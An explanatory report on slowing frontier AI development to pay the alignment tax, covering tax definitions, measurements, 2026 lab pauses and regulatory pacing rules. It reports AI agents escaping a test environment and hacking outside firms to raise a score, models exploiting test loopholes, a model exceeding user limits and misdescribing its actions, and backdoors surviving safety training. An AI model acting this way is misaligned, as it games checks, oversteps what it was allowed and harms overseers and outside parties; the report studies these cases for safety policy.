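# Slowing AI development to pay the alignment tax, and whether long timelines make a coordinated slowdown more plausible

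## The argument and the background it needs

The alignment tax is the extra time, money or computing power, or the loss of performance, that developers must accept to make an AI system aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals they intend, compared with an equally capable system that lacks this assurance. One proposal for paying the tax is to slow the development of the most capable systems so that safety research has time to catch up. A company that slows down alone may lose its position to a rival, so most versions of the proposal need several companies or governments to agree to slow down together. A further claim is that such an agreement is more plausible if very powerful AI is still many years away.

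### How developers build a frontier model

The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers that build them. A frontier model is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple calculations. Engineers train the network instead of writing its behaviour by hand. Training adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, whenever the model makes a mistake. It requires data, algorithms (the methods of training) and compute (specialised chips, and the data centres and electricity that run them). A better algorithm can achieve the same capability with fewer chips, so a limit on chips alone would slow progress without stopping it.

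Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe AI development in overlapping stages. Developers first collect and filter text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate between refining and testing the model until it meets their specifications. Then they add filters, tools and an interface, release the product and monitor it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

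Capability is what a model can do, and alignment concerns what it does with that ability. A capable model can be misaligned because training rewards whatever scores well, which may differ from what the developers wanted. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that act on a computer with little supervision) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to raise their score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Only capable agents could have done this, and nobody had asked them to. Testing does not reliably catch such problems before release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a good result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

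Safety work competes with a lab's other work for the same resources. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides a lab's compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, which includes alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. In Gan's numerical scenario, a lab at full speed gives half its compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety. Gan assumed these shares rather than taking them from any lab's accounts. Skilled staff are also scarce, and each week of testing before a release gives competitors another week to release first. But some work that makes a model better behaved, such as rewarding it for answers that people prefer, also makes it a better product.

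### Five premises

The case for a coordinated slowdown, together with the claim about dates, rests on five premises:

1. Alignment has a cost.
2. Competition discourages developers from paying it.
3. Extra time would help them pay it.
4. Rivals could agree to take that time.
5. Agreement is likelier if powerful AI is further off.

Each premise can fail separately, and the damage to the argument differs from case to case.

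*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the alignment tax as a burden of computation and time that slows development. Its size depends on the technique. The method in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic data to the ordinary training mix and appears to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. If every important technique imposed a tax this small, developers could adopt them all as routine and would have little reason to slow down.

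Techniques with a low alignment tax are also the ones developers are most likely to use, according to the same paper. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, explains the role of competition in economic terms. A lab that speeds up improves its own odds of commercial leadership but bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would hit every lab. One expert comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, attributes severe harm to companies that cut corners on safety under pressure. But another predicts that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for fear of a backlash from the public and regulators. If that fear were strong enough, each company would pay the tax without an agreement.

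The value of extra time depends on what researchers do with it. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The whole case for delay depends on that number. If it is close to zero, a slowdown does little more than postpone the catastrophe.

Even if all of this holds and everyone would prefer a slower pace, rivals may still fail to agree because they distrust one another or cannot check what happens in each other's data centres. Axios calls the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back.

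The claim that long timelines make a coordinated slowdown more plausible is a comparison, so it is easy to overrate. If twenty extra years raised the chance of an agreement from 2 percent to 6 percent, agreement would be three times as likely but would still probably not happen. Agreement could also be quite feasible but more likely when powerful AI is close than when it is far off, if governments act only once the danger is plain to see.

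### Grace's essay and the six-month letter

For years, people who feared a catastrophe from AI mostly tried to make AI safe and seldom tried to delay it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, asked why. Grace had noticed a double standard in the field, where people would spend a decade trying to design a safe superhuman machine but dismissed as hopeless any plan that required coordinating many people. Grace used "slowing down" to cover reducing the general speed of progress, moving people and money from riskier research to other research, and halting some kinds of work until researchers could be confident of its safety.

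Grace listed cases where people had held back a valuable technology, to counter the view that nobody can. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list also includes human cloning, nuclear energy and geoengineering. These cases establish that caution often outweighs profit. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few of them involved a handful of rivals who each expected a decisive advantage from going first. Nuclear and biological weapons are closer to AI in this respect, but Grace was unsure whether restraint there reflected caution or the limited usefulness of some of the weapons.

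Grace also doubted that AI development is an arms race in the technical sense, and used three small games to explain why. In the arms race, a player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes the other's 10 units. In the "suicide race", if anyone builds, everyone loses their 10 units. In the mixed game, building has a 50 percent chance of causing that loss, and otherwise the arms race rules apply. One player's expected payoffs are as follows.

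| Game | Only this player builds | Both build | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | +9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Suicide race | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| Mixed, 50 percent | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, building is the better choice in the arms race and the worse choice in the suicide race. In the mixed game, the best choice is to copy the rival. If the rival builds, building yields −6 and holding back yields −10. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 0 and building yields −1. Two players who trust each other to hold back can therefore both do so, because neither would gain by cheating.

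How far this applies to AI depends on the payoffs, which Grace invented for illustration and which make extinction no worse than losing to the rival. With these payoffs, copying the rival is best when the chance of catastrophe is between 45 and 90 percent, and below 45 percent the game is an ordinary arms race. If extinction were ten times as bad as losing, the lower threshold would drop to about 8 percent. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 percent. That range suggests an arms race under the original payoffs, but it includes the 8 percent threshold. So two governments with the same estimate of the danger could be playing different games, depending on how much worse they think extinction is than defeat.

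Grace accepted that huge efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years, but argued that even this could be valuable. Safety research would continue in the meantime, relations between states might improve, and public opinion can turn within weeks, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic. The points about states and public opinion anticipate the claim that long timelines make agreement more likely, because both assume that more time gives the politics more chances to change. Grace also acknowledged that it may be wiser to save the delay for later if the total delay available is limited and safety research works better with more advanced systems to study. The essay ends by tentatively supporting a slowdown and arguing more firmly that the idea deserved serious thought.

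The idea reached the newspapers three months later, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators and a system for tracking large concentrations of compute. The institute lists 31,810 signatures on its page.

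No pause followed the public appeal, and developers went on to release stronger systems, as *Against Coercion* (2026) records. The appeal's failure is weak evidence about whether rivals could ever agree. The signatories offered no way for one lab to confirm that another had stopped, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time, and no lab had promised to stop if the others did.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign, and later gave a reason that concerns research rather than verification. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well: the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone to a significant degree, so there was little misbehaviour to study. If that is right, a month of delay is more useful when dangerous AI is close. So even if a slowdown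 is easier to agree on when dangerous AI is far off, the extra time may be least useful for research then. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for slower capability progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

### Slowdowns, timelines and takeoff

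A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier capability progress. A pause is a slowdown in which that progress stops for a period. The proposals of 2026 mostly use the word "pacing". In Amodei's version, which he says explicitly does not mean halting training, companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. Under that definition, a company could develop AI at full speed up to the specified level and then wait.

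A timeline is an estimate of how long it will take to reach critical capability, the level at which a misaligned system could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Careful forecasters spread their probability over many dates. The takeoff period is the time between AI that automates AI engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Forecasters estimate its length separately from the timeline. For example, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by the evaluation group METR, forecasts when automation will arrive and leaves the speed of what follows to other models.

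A long timeline can end in a short takeoff because the two depend on different things. The date of the first automated engineer depends on how hard that system is to build. After that date, AI does much of the research that produces the next AI, and each improvement can speed up the one after it. Eli Lifland's forecast in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) allows for both, with a 10 percent chance that full automation of coding would come after 2085 and a 30 percent chance that, once it came, AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything would follow within a year. The AI Futures Project has since moved towards shorter timelines, which does not affect this argument. The two may still be related. If automation comes late because new ideas are getting harder to find, the same difficulty would probably slow the takeoff as well.

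Suppose the first automated AI engineer appears in January 2050 and events follow the full-speed path in Gan's racing model. The takeoff period lasts 18 months and ends in mid-2051. The first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. Gan's calibration also places three quarters of the total danger in those last 3 months. Governments would have had more than two decades to negotiate before the automated engineer appeared, but if they waited for it before they began, they would have about 15 months before the most dangerous stretch.

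## What an alignment tax is and how large it may be

Whether 15 months would be enough to make such a system safe depends on the size of the alignment tax. Writers have used the term for several kinds of burden, and a delay directly addresses only one of them.

### From extra development time to a tax

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, each trying to build an AGI, an AI with general abilities like a person's. One hurries where it can but takes enough care to have more than a 25 percent chance of building an aligned system. The other takes every shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would normally need at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is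 less. The careful project would therefore take at least four and a half years if the careless one took three, and at least twelve if the careless one took ten.

Yudkowsky reasoned from ordinary engineering, where a careful team builds extra parts to monitor the system, runs longer tests and requires more approvals for changes. When something surprising happens, it stops to find the cause, while a careless team would try patches until the program ran again. NASA wrote almost error-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. Such comparisons make it likely that alignment takes longer, but they are weaker support for the figure of 50 percent, which Yudkowsky offered as a sensible working assumption and did not derive from data.

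Many of the comparisons also concern reliability. A rocket that explodes is useless to its owner, so even a selfish builder pays to prevent explosions. But an AI system can work very well while pursuing the wrong goal. Paul Christiano's conference talk *AI alignment landscape* (2019) separated these problems by dividing the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects on the world. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a summary of the talk that the tax applies to alignment, not competence. Developers already have commercial reasons to pay for competence.

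The alignment tax page on LessWrong, an online forum, describes two limiting cases. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one and costs no more, so nobody has a reason to release the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all the system's usefulness, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and none at all. According to the page, the actual tax is probably somewhere between the two.

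Christiano distinguished two responses to a tax in this middle range. One is to get companies and governments to pay it. The EA Forum's entry mentions persuading individual developers and helping groups to coordinate as ways to do this. The other is to reduce the tax, either by making existing algorithms easier to align or by speeding up work on algorithms that are already easy to align. A coordinated slowdown is a way of paying the tax, although researchers may also use the time to reduce it. If the tax on a particular design were at its maximum, no delay would be long enough to align that design, and the time would be useful only for finding a different one.

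### Lost performance, development effort and time

In 2022 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, distinguished three kinds of alignment tax. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, compute and payments to people who judge the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to align a pre-trained model well enough to release it.

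Leike suggested expressing the performance tax as the extra compute that the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. Suppose the aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to do as well as the unaligned model does with a single answer. It then uses twice the compute, which is a tax of 100 percent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one answer on the rest, the tax is 30 percent. (Leike gave 40 percent for this case, which counts the first answer as an extra.)

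A model can have almost no performance tax and a large time tax. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, came close to this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's outputs, then trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

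The contractors preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. But the first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. When the team mixed ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning, scores improved on all of these tests. Sentence completion rose above GPT-3's level, while reading comprehension and translation stayed somewhat below it.

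The reinforcement learning run also took little compute: 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Leike roughly guessed that the whole development tax, including staff and data, was 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. But by Leike's account the process took about nine months, so a rival that skipped it could have released a model most of a year earlier. Anyone who looked only at the benchmark scores would have missed this delay and concluded that the tax was close to zero. The team could later produce a fairly good model within three months because it reused data and code.

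A slowdown directly covers the part of the alignment tax that consists of extra development time. It can reduce the other parts, such as lost accuracy and the need for more researchers and chips, only through what people do in the meantime. For example, they might find a training method that sacrifices less performance.

How much each kind of tax matters also depends on how the model is used. A company that sells a slightly weaker model may lose customers. The lost performance matters less if the company uses the model internally for alignment research, because it is not competing for customers there. Leike argued that the time tax would still matter, because alignment has to keep up with capabilities.

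### A mathematical definition

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines the performance tax mathematically. As a model processes text, it represents its intermediate results as lists of numbers, and a list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in that space. Earlier research gives this assumption some support, since a single direction appears to control much of whether a model refuses a request.

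The definition then takes four steps:

1. Let v be an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of more safety. Let c be an arrow of length 1 for a capability such as reasoning, pointing the way in which a small shift raises the score fastest.
2. Alignment training shifts the model's internal state by some amount δ. Developers usually penalise training that moves the model too far from its original version, so the length of δ can be at most a budget B.
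3. The safety gain, ΔS, is the part of the shift that lies along v. The capability change, ΔC, is the part that lies along c.
4. The tax rate, τ, is the squared length of the part of v that lies within the space of the capability directions. With a single capability it equals cos²α, where α is the angle between v and c.

The largest safety gain available for a given capability change is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

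If developers insist on no change in capability, ΔC is 0 and the most safety they can gain is B√(1 − τ). Suppose the angle α is 120 degrees, so that cos α is −0.5 and τ is 0.25. A shift along the safety direction gains the full B in safety but loses 0.5B in capability. A shift at right angles to the capability direction gains 0.87B in safety, 13 percent less than the maximum, and loses no capability.

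The square in step 4 removes the sign of cos α. Young describes a tax rate close to 1 as the case in which any gain in safety reduces capability by nearly as much. By Young's own equation, this holds only if the two directions are opposite. If they point the same way, α is 0 and ΔS equals ΔC, so safety training makes the model more capable. Young acknowledges this possibility elsewhere and calls it a negative tax. The rate therefore measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, while the sign of cos α determines whether safety training raises or lowers capability.

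*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) provides rough numbers for reasoning in two models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers located a safety direction, based on refusals, and a direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning. From the middle layers onward, the two directions were slightly opposed, with a cosine of about −0.13. Young's formula converts this to a tax rate of about 0.017. A shift straight along the safety direction would reduce reasoning by 13 percent of the safety gain, but a shift that left reasoning unchanged would lose less than 1 percent of that gain. On these figures, most of the tax comes from imprecise training and is avoidable.

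Some training methods already aim for such shifts. Young cites 2026 work by Niu and colleagues, whose method improved safety while losing less than 1 percent on most benchmarks, with the exceptions in mathematics and coding.

Young also considers how the tax changes as models grow, and splits it into two parts. The first comes from overlap in the tasks themselves. Writing persuasively and writing manipulatively both require a good model of the reader's beliefs, so a larger network would not separate them. The second is accidental and arises because a network with limited room must crowd unrelated features together. If 100 unrelated capabilities lie in random directions, they add about 2.4 percentage points to the tax rate in a space of 4,096 dimensions and 0.6 points in one of 16,384. This second part does not shrink if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions.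 Young proposes measuring the tax on each task across a family of models. If the tax keeps falling with size, the overlap was accidental, but if it levels off, developers face a lasting trade-off.

Young acknowledges several limits to this account. The real directions may be curved, and the equations hold only for small shifts from the original model. They describe average inputs, so they don't cover attackers who search for the worst one. They also take the safety direction as given, although choosing it may be the harder problem. The definition also counts only lost performance, not staff or time, and this omission matters more for the case for delay than the limits Young lists. A model with a tax rate of zero could still need a year of testing before anyone knew that training had moved it in the right direction.

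### Measurements on recent models

The largest reported performance taxes come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 safety examples. One version learned from immediate refusals with a short, fixed piece of reasoning, and another from SafeChain, a set of examples with long reasoning. The team then tested each version's accuracy on mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

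| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With immediate refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

A loss of 7 points of accuracy roughly halved the harmful answers, and a loss of 31 points almost eliminated them. A figure for the tax therefore means little without the level of safety reached. The refusal-trained model also scored lower than the same model had before its reasoning training. The refusal training took only about ten minutes on eight chips, whereas InstructGPT took nine months but had only a small performance tax.

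A larger loss in capability did not always bring more safety. On a second reasoning model, SafeChain lowered the score on the science questions by about 1 point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. On a third, the score fell by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

Huang and colleagues wrote that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. But their safety stage contained no ordinary reasoning examples, so it lacked the kind of mixing that had limited the drop in InstructGPT's scores. The version trained on immediate refusals may simply have learned to think less. The team also suspected that a model loses less reasoning ability when the safety examples resemble its own writing.

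Later work fits that suspicion. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety examples, and reports a favourable balance of safety and reasoning in two families of open models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes in its overview of the field another approach, which during the safety stage freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains on examples of moderate difficulty with automatically checkable rewards, and counts a tax only if reasoning falls below the original model's level.

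Some of the newest measurements of the alignment tax are small. *Addition by Subtraction* (November 2026) reports the effects of a safety method on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Scores changed by between −3.2 and +0.7 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by between −3.7 and +0.6 points on a set of science questions. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, improved by 9 to 14 points for every model. Whether the method imposed a tax at all depends on how much weight one gives to each test.

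Benchmarks can also miss part of the alignment tax. A model may keep its score in mathematics but refuse harmless requests or answer them more vaguely. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) therefore defines the tax as the usefulness lost on requests that deserve a helpful answer, and compares it across languages. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and should not assume that a loss is unavoidable. That is a fair reading of the evidence on performance, but most of these experiments define safety as refusing harmful requests and use models far smaller than those at the frontier.

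### GPT-6.1 Astra and the time tax

At the frontier, the clearest examples of an alignment tax in 2026 were delays. After its agents escaped in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also expanded automatic monitoring of its models, which added roughly 20 percent to the compute used by the monitored activities. In September it again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

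Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. The model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and it described its actions less reliably. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

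This is a time tax in Leike's sense. OpenAI had a more capable model it could have sold but held back its release because it lacked sufficient assurance about the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the model as an example of holding back a release when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company adds that its new requirements, which include stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, slow the pace of releases.

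Part of the alignment tax could also have been lost performance. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A model that stops at every obstacle to ask for permission is safer but finishes less work. OpenAI might have released such a model on schedule, but it chose to spend time looking for a version that would persist at difficult tasks and stay within its authorised scope.

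The case does not measure the tax cleanly. Some of the delay went into isolating computers from the internet, and isolation contains a misaligned model without making it aligned. OpenAI told the public about the model's failures but did not estimate how many weeks better alignment would take. It did say that halting its training set it back against competitors, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

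### Whether present taxes predict the tax at critical capability

A slowdown would have to cover the alignment tax on systems at critical capability, which do not exist yet. The best reason to expect a manageable tax is that some parts of it have grown more slowly than the models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which training on human feedback reduced the abilities of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved those of models with 13 and 52 billion.

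Canale also reanalysed data on text classifiers of eight sizes. Going by the model names, the largest had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Researchers had trained each classifier to resist attacks that used specially altered text, and Canale measured how much compute this training took to bring the attacks' success rate down to 10 percent. The compute grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. As a share of pre-training compute, it fell from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

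If every alignment problem followed this pattern, the tax would become a shrinking share of the cost of building a frontier model. In a second experiment, on models with up to 72 billion parameters, the compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the estimated exponent was 0.89, but this estimate was too uncertain to show whether the compute needed grows more slowly than model size.

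Canale also proves that trends on small models can mislead if the total cost is a sum of parts that grow at different rates. Suppose the cost is 99 × N^0.5 + N^1.5, where N is a model's size relative to the smallest model. The slowly growing term dominates at first, and the cost rises from 100 to about 345 as N goes from 1 to 10. Extending that trend to a model 10,000 times the smallest size gives a predicted cost of about 14,000, but the true cost would be about 1,010,000, more than 70 times as much. In Canale's data on false answers and risky dispositions, the growth rates did rise at the larger sizes.

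Hidden problems also distort the measurements, because a failure that nobody detects adds nothing to the measured tax. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that caused bad behaviour, in models of five sizes. Trainers who knew the trigger removed the backdoor with at most 256 examples. When they did not know the trigger, the backdoor survived ordinary safety training in four of the five sizes. A dangerous system may have a similar fault that no human planted, and the main part of the tax would then be the work of finding it.

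Leike gave a separate reason to expect a jump in the time tax. Methods such as the one behind InstructGPT depend on people who can tell good answers from bad ones. Once models do work that people cannot judge, developers need new methods, and practice with the old ones does not help them develop the new ones sooner. Yudkowsky's argument also supports expecting a jump. If engineers do not know which part of a system will nearly fail, they have to overbuild all of it. They cannot learn from a failed first attempt if the failure is irreversible.

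Developers may be able to hand much of this work to AI. OpenAI expects its models to drive most of its security work soon, and argues that this will let its safeguards improve as its models become more capable. That could reduce the time tax considerably if people can trust the models that do the checking. If they can't, people have to check those models too, and the speed of human judgement again limits how fast the work can go.

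On these arguments, the performance tax is more predictable than the time tax. Researchers have repeatedly reduced the performance tax with better training, and in several experiments it fell as models grew. The time tax has no comparable trend. It fell from about nine months to three when OpenAI reused the InstructGPT methods, but increased safety requirements slowed the company's releases in 2026, when its models began to act on their own. A tax of a few weeks would fit easily within the 15 months of the 2050 example, but Yudkowsky's two years would not.

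## How slowing down could pay the tax

When alignment work needs more time than is available, developers can make up the difference in three ways. A developer that is ahead can stop and use its lead to do the safety work. All developers can slow down together. Or a developer can move compute from capability research to safety research, so that the safety work takes less time.

### A three-month lead and a nine-month tax

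Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its only rival, and its next model would reach critical capability. Aligning that model takes nine months. If the leader holds back alone, the rival catches up after three months and may carry on without doing the alignment work. The lead therefore covers only three months of the nine-month alignment tax.

If both developers stop for six months and then resume, the rival needs those six months plus three months of work to catch up, so the leader gets the nine months it needs. If they agree instead to work at half their usual pace, the rival takes six months to do what would have taken three. That doubles the lead to six months, which is still three months too short. Both would have to slow to a third of their usual pace to give the leader all nine.

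These figures assume that safety work continues at full speed. If it also slowed by half, alignment would take 18 months, and the six-month lead would cover a third of that time, the same share as before. The example also deals only with the leader's model. The rival still has to align its own, unless the leader shares its methods.

A lead may last longer than it appears to, because followers learn from the leader. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Much of China's progress comes from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and from algorithms that Americans discovered. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six or seven months behind, and 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

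The same article considers what would happen if American labs kept developing at full speed but released each model six months later. If Chinese labs gain about six months by following the leader, they would lose roughly as much as the Americans gave up, and the balance might hardly change. But delaying releases would not slow development inside the labs. Developers would have longer to test each finished model, while the next one, with its own alignment tax, would still arrive on the usual date.

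Anthropic has given up part of a lead by slowing down, although a leader may not dare to do so when a rival is close. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, and that Amodei later wrote that this probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. The article is sceptical of the company's later six-week delay in pre-training, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. Rivals cannot observe such a delay either, so they cannot match it.

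Moving compute to safety could shorten the nine months of work. In Gan's scenario, a lab that stops capability research and gives the freed compute to safety has 11 times its usual safety compute but learns only 2.16 times as fast. Half of its usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since some of that learning comes from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety. At that rate, nine months of work would take a little over four months. The lead would cover three of those months, and a mutual hold of about five weeks would cover the rest. However, Gan assumed these returns, and extra chips would save much less time if the work depends mainly on human judgement.

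### Why the timing of a delay matters

The six-month hold in the example works because it comes when the leader is about to build the critical model. If the same hold had come three years earlier and both developers had then resumed as before, the leader would still reach that point with a three-month lead and the full six-month tax ahead of it.

In 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman, then a researcher at AI Impacts, argued that time is more valuable near critical capability because researchers then have powerful models to work with, the strategic situation is clearer and there are more opportunities to act. Stein-Perlman also argued that extra time at that point helps developers pay the alignment tax, since a developer with longer to work on its critical model can do more to align it and is more willing to do so. Stein-Perlman thought the size of these benefits was uncertain but important to the case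 for slowing down.

An early slowdown can reduce the time available later. In Stein-Perlman's example, labs agree to spend less on compute now and then increase their spending faster. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes a critical window, the range of capabilities in which preparation achieves most but the systems are not yet very dangerous. A short pause before the window only postpones it. Chips and algorithms also improve during the pause, and this unused capacity, called an overhang, lets developers move faster once the pause ends.

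Suppose developers would normally take 12 months to cross the window. If they pause for six months just before it and then advance at one and a half times the normal pace, they cross it in eight months, so the pause loses them four months when time is most useful. If they worked at half pace inside the window instead, they would have 24 months there.

A constant limit can have a similar weakness even if it stays in force throughout. The AI Futures Project points out that fixing capability research's share of compute adds most of the extra time at relatively low capability levels. In Gan's equations, giving capability research 7.7 percent of compute instead of 50 percent lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 30, but about 11 of the 12 extra months fall in the first half of the capability gain. The second half takes just under four months instead of about three. By the halfway point,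 the slowed lab has about 3.6 times as much compute as it would have had there at full speed, so its small research share supports much more work.

Gan's model partly contradicts Stein-Perlman's view of when to pause. In the model's baseline, a month of safety research is most valuable at the start of the takeoff period, because what researchers learn protects every later model and the current model is still fairly safe to keep running. If research productivity triples as models improve, and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applies by the end, the best time to begin a year-long pause moves to about nine months into the 18-month period. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because even the start of Gan's takeoff period is late by the standards of 2023.

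### Six rules for slowing a lab

Gan compares six rules that a regulator could impose on a frontier lab. The AI Futures Project proposed four of them: compute floors, a pause during which all compute serves customers, a lag on research models and a risk ceiling. The other two are variants that put more compute into safety. The percentages and the nine-month lag in the table are the AI Futures Project's examples. The comparisons with the usual share of compute that goes to safety use Gan's figure of 5 percent.

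| Rule | What it restricts | What inspectors must check | Safety work it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute serves customers and 25% goes to safety research | How the lab classifies its compute; whether it publishes the safety research | Five times the usual share, over a longer period |
| Pause, all compute to customers | No compute for capability or safety research | That no compute trains or improves models | Only work that needs no dedicated compute |
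| Pause with safety work | No capability research; its compute goes to safety | That capability research has stopped and the freed compute really serves safety | Eleven times the usual share |
| Lag on research models | Capability researchers may use only AI models at least nine months old | Which models the researchers use | The usual share, over a longer period |
| Safety floor | A minimum share for safety, taken from customers | How the lab classifies its compute; whether it publishes the safety research | A larger share, but no extra time |
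| Risk ceiling | A maximum risk of catastrophe per month, such as 1% for each company | The risk itself, as judged by outside assessors | A larger share whenever the ceiling forces the lab to slow down |

The pause in which all compute serves customers is the simplest to enforce, but it does the least for alignment. Safety learning continues at half its usual speed in Gan's scenario, so the mutual hold in the earlier example would have to last 12 months instead of six. The pause also has loopholes. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate training data in advance and their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run. It treats this pause as a stopgap until regulators can enforce something better.

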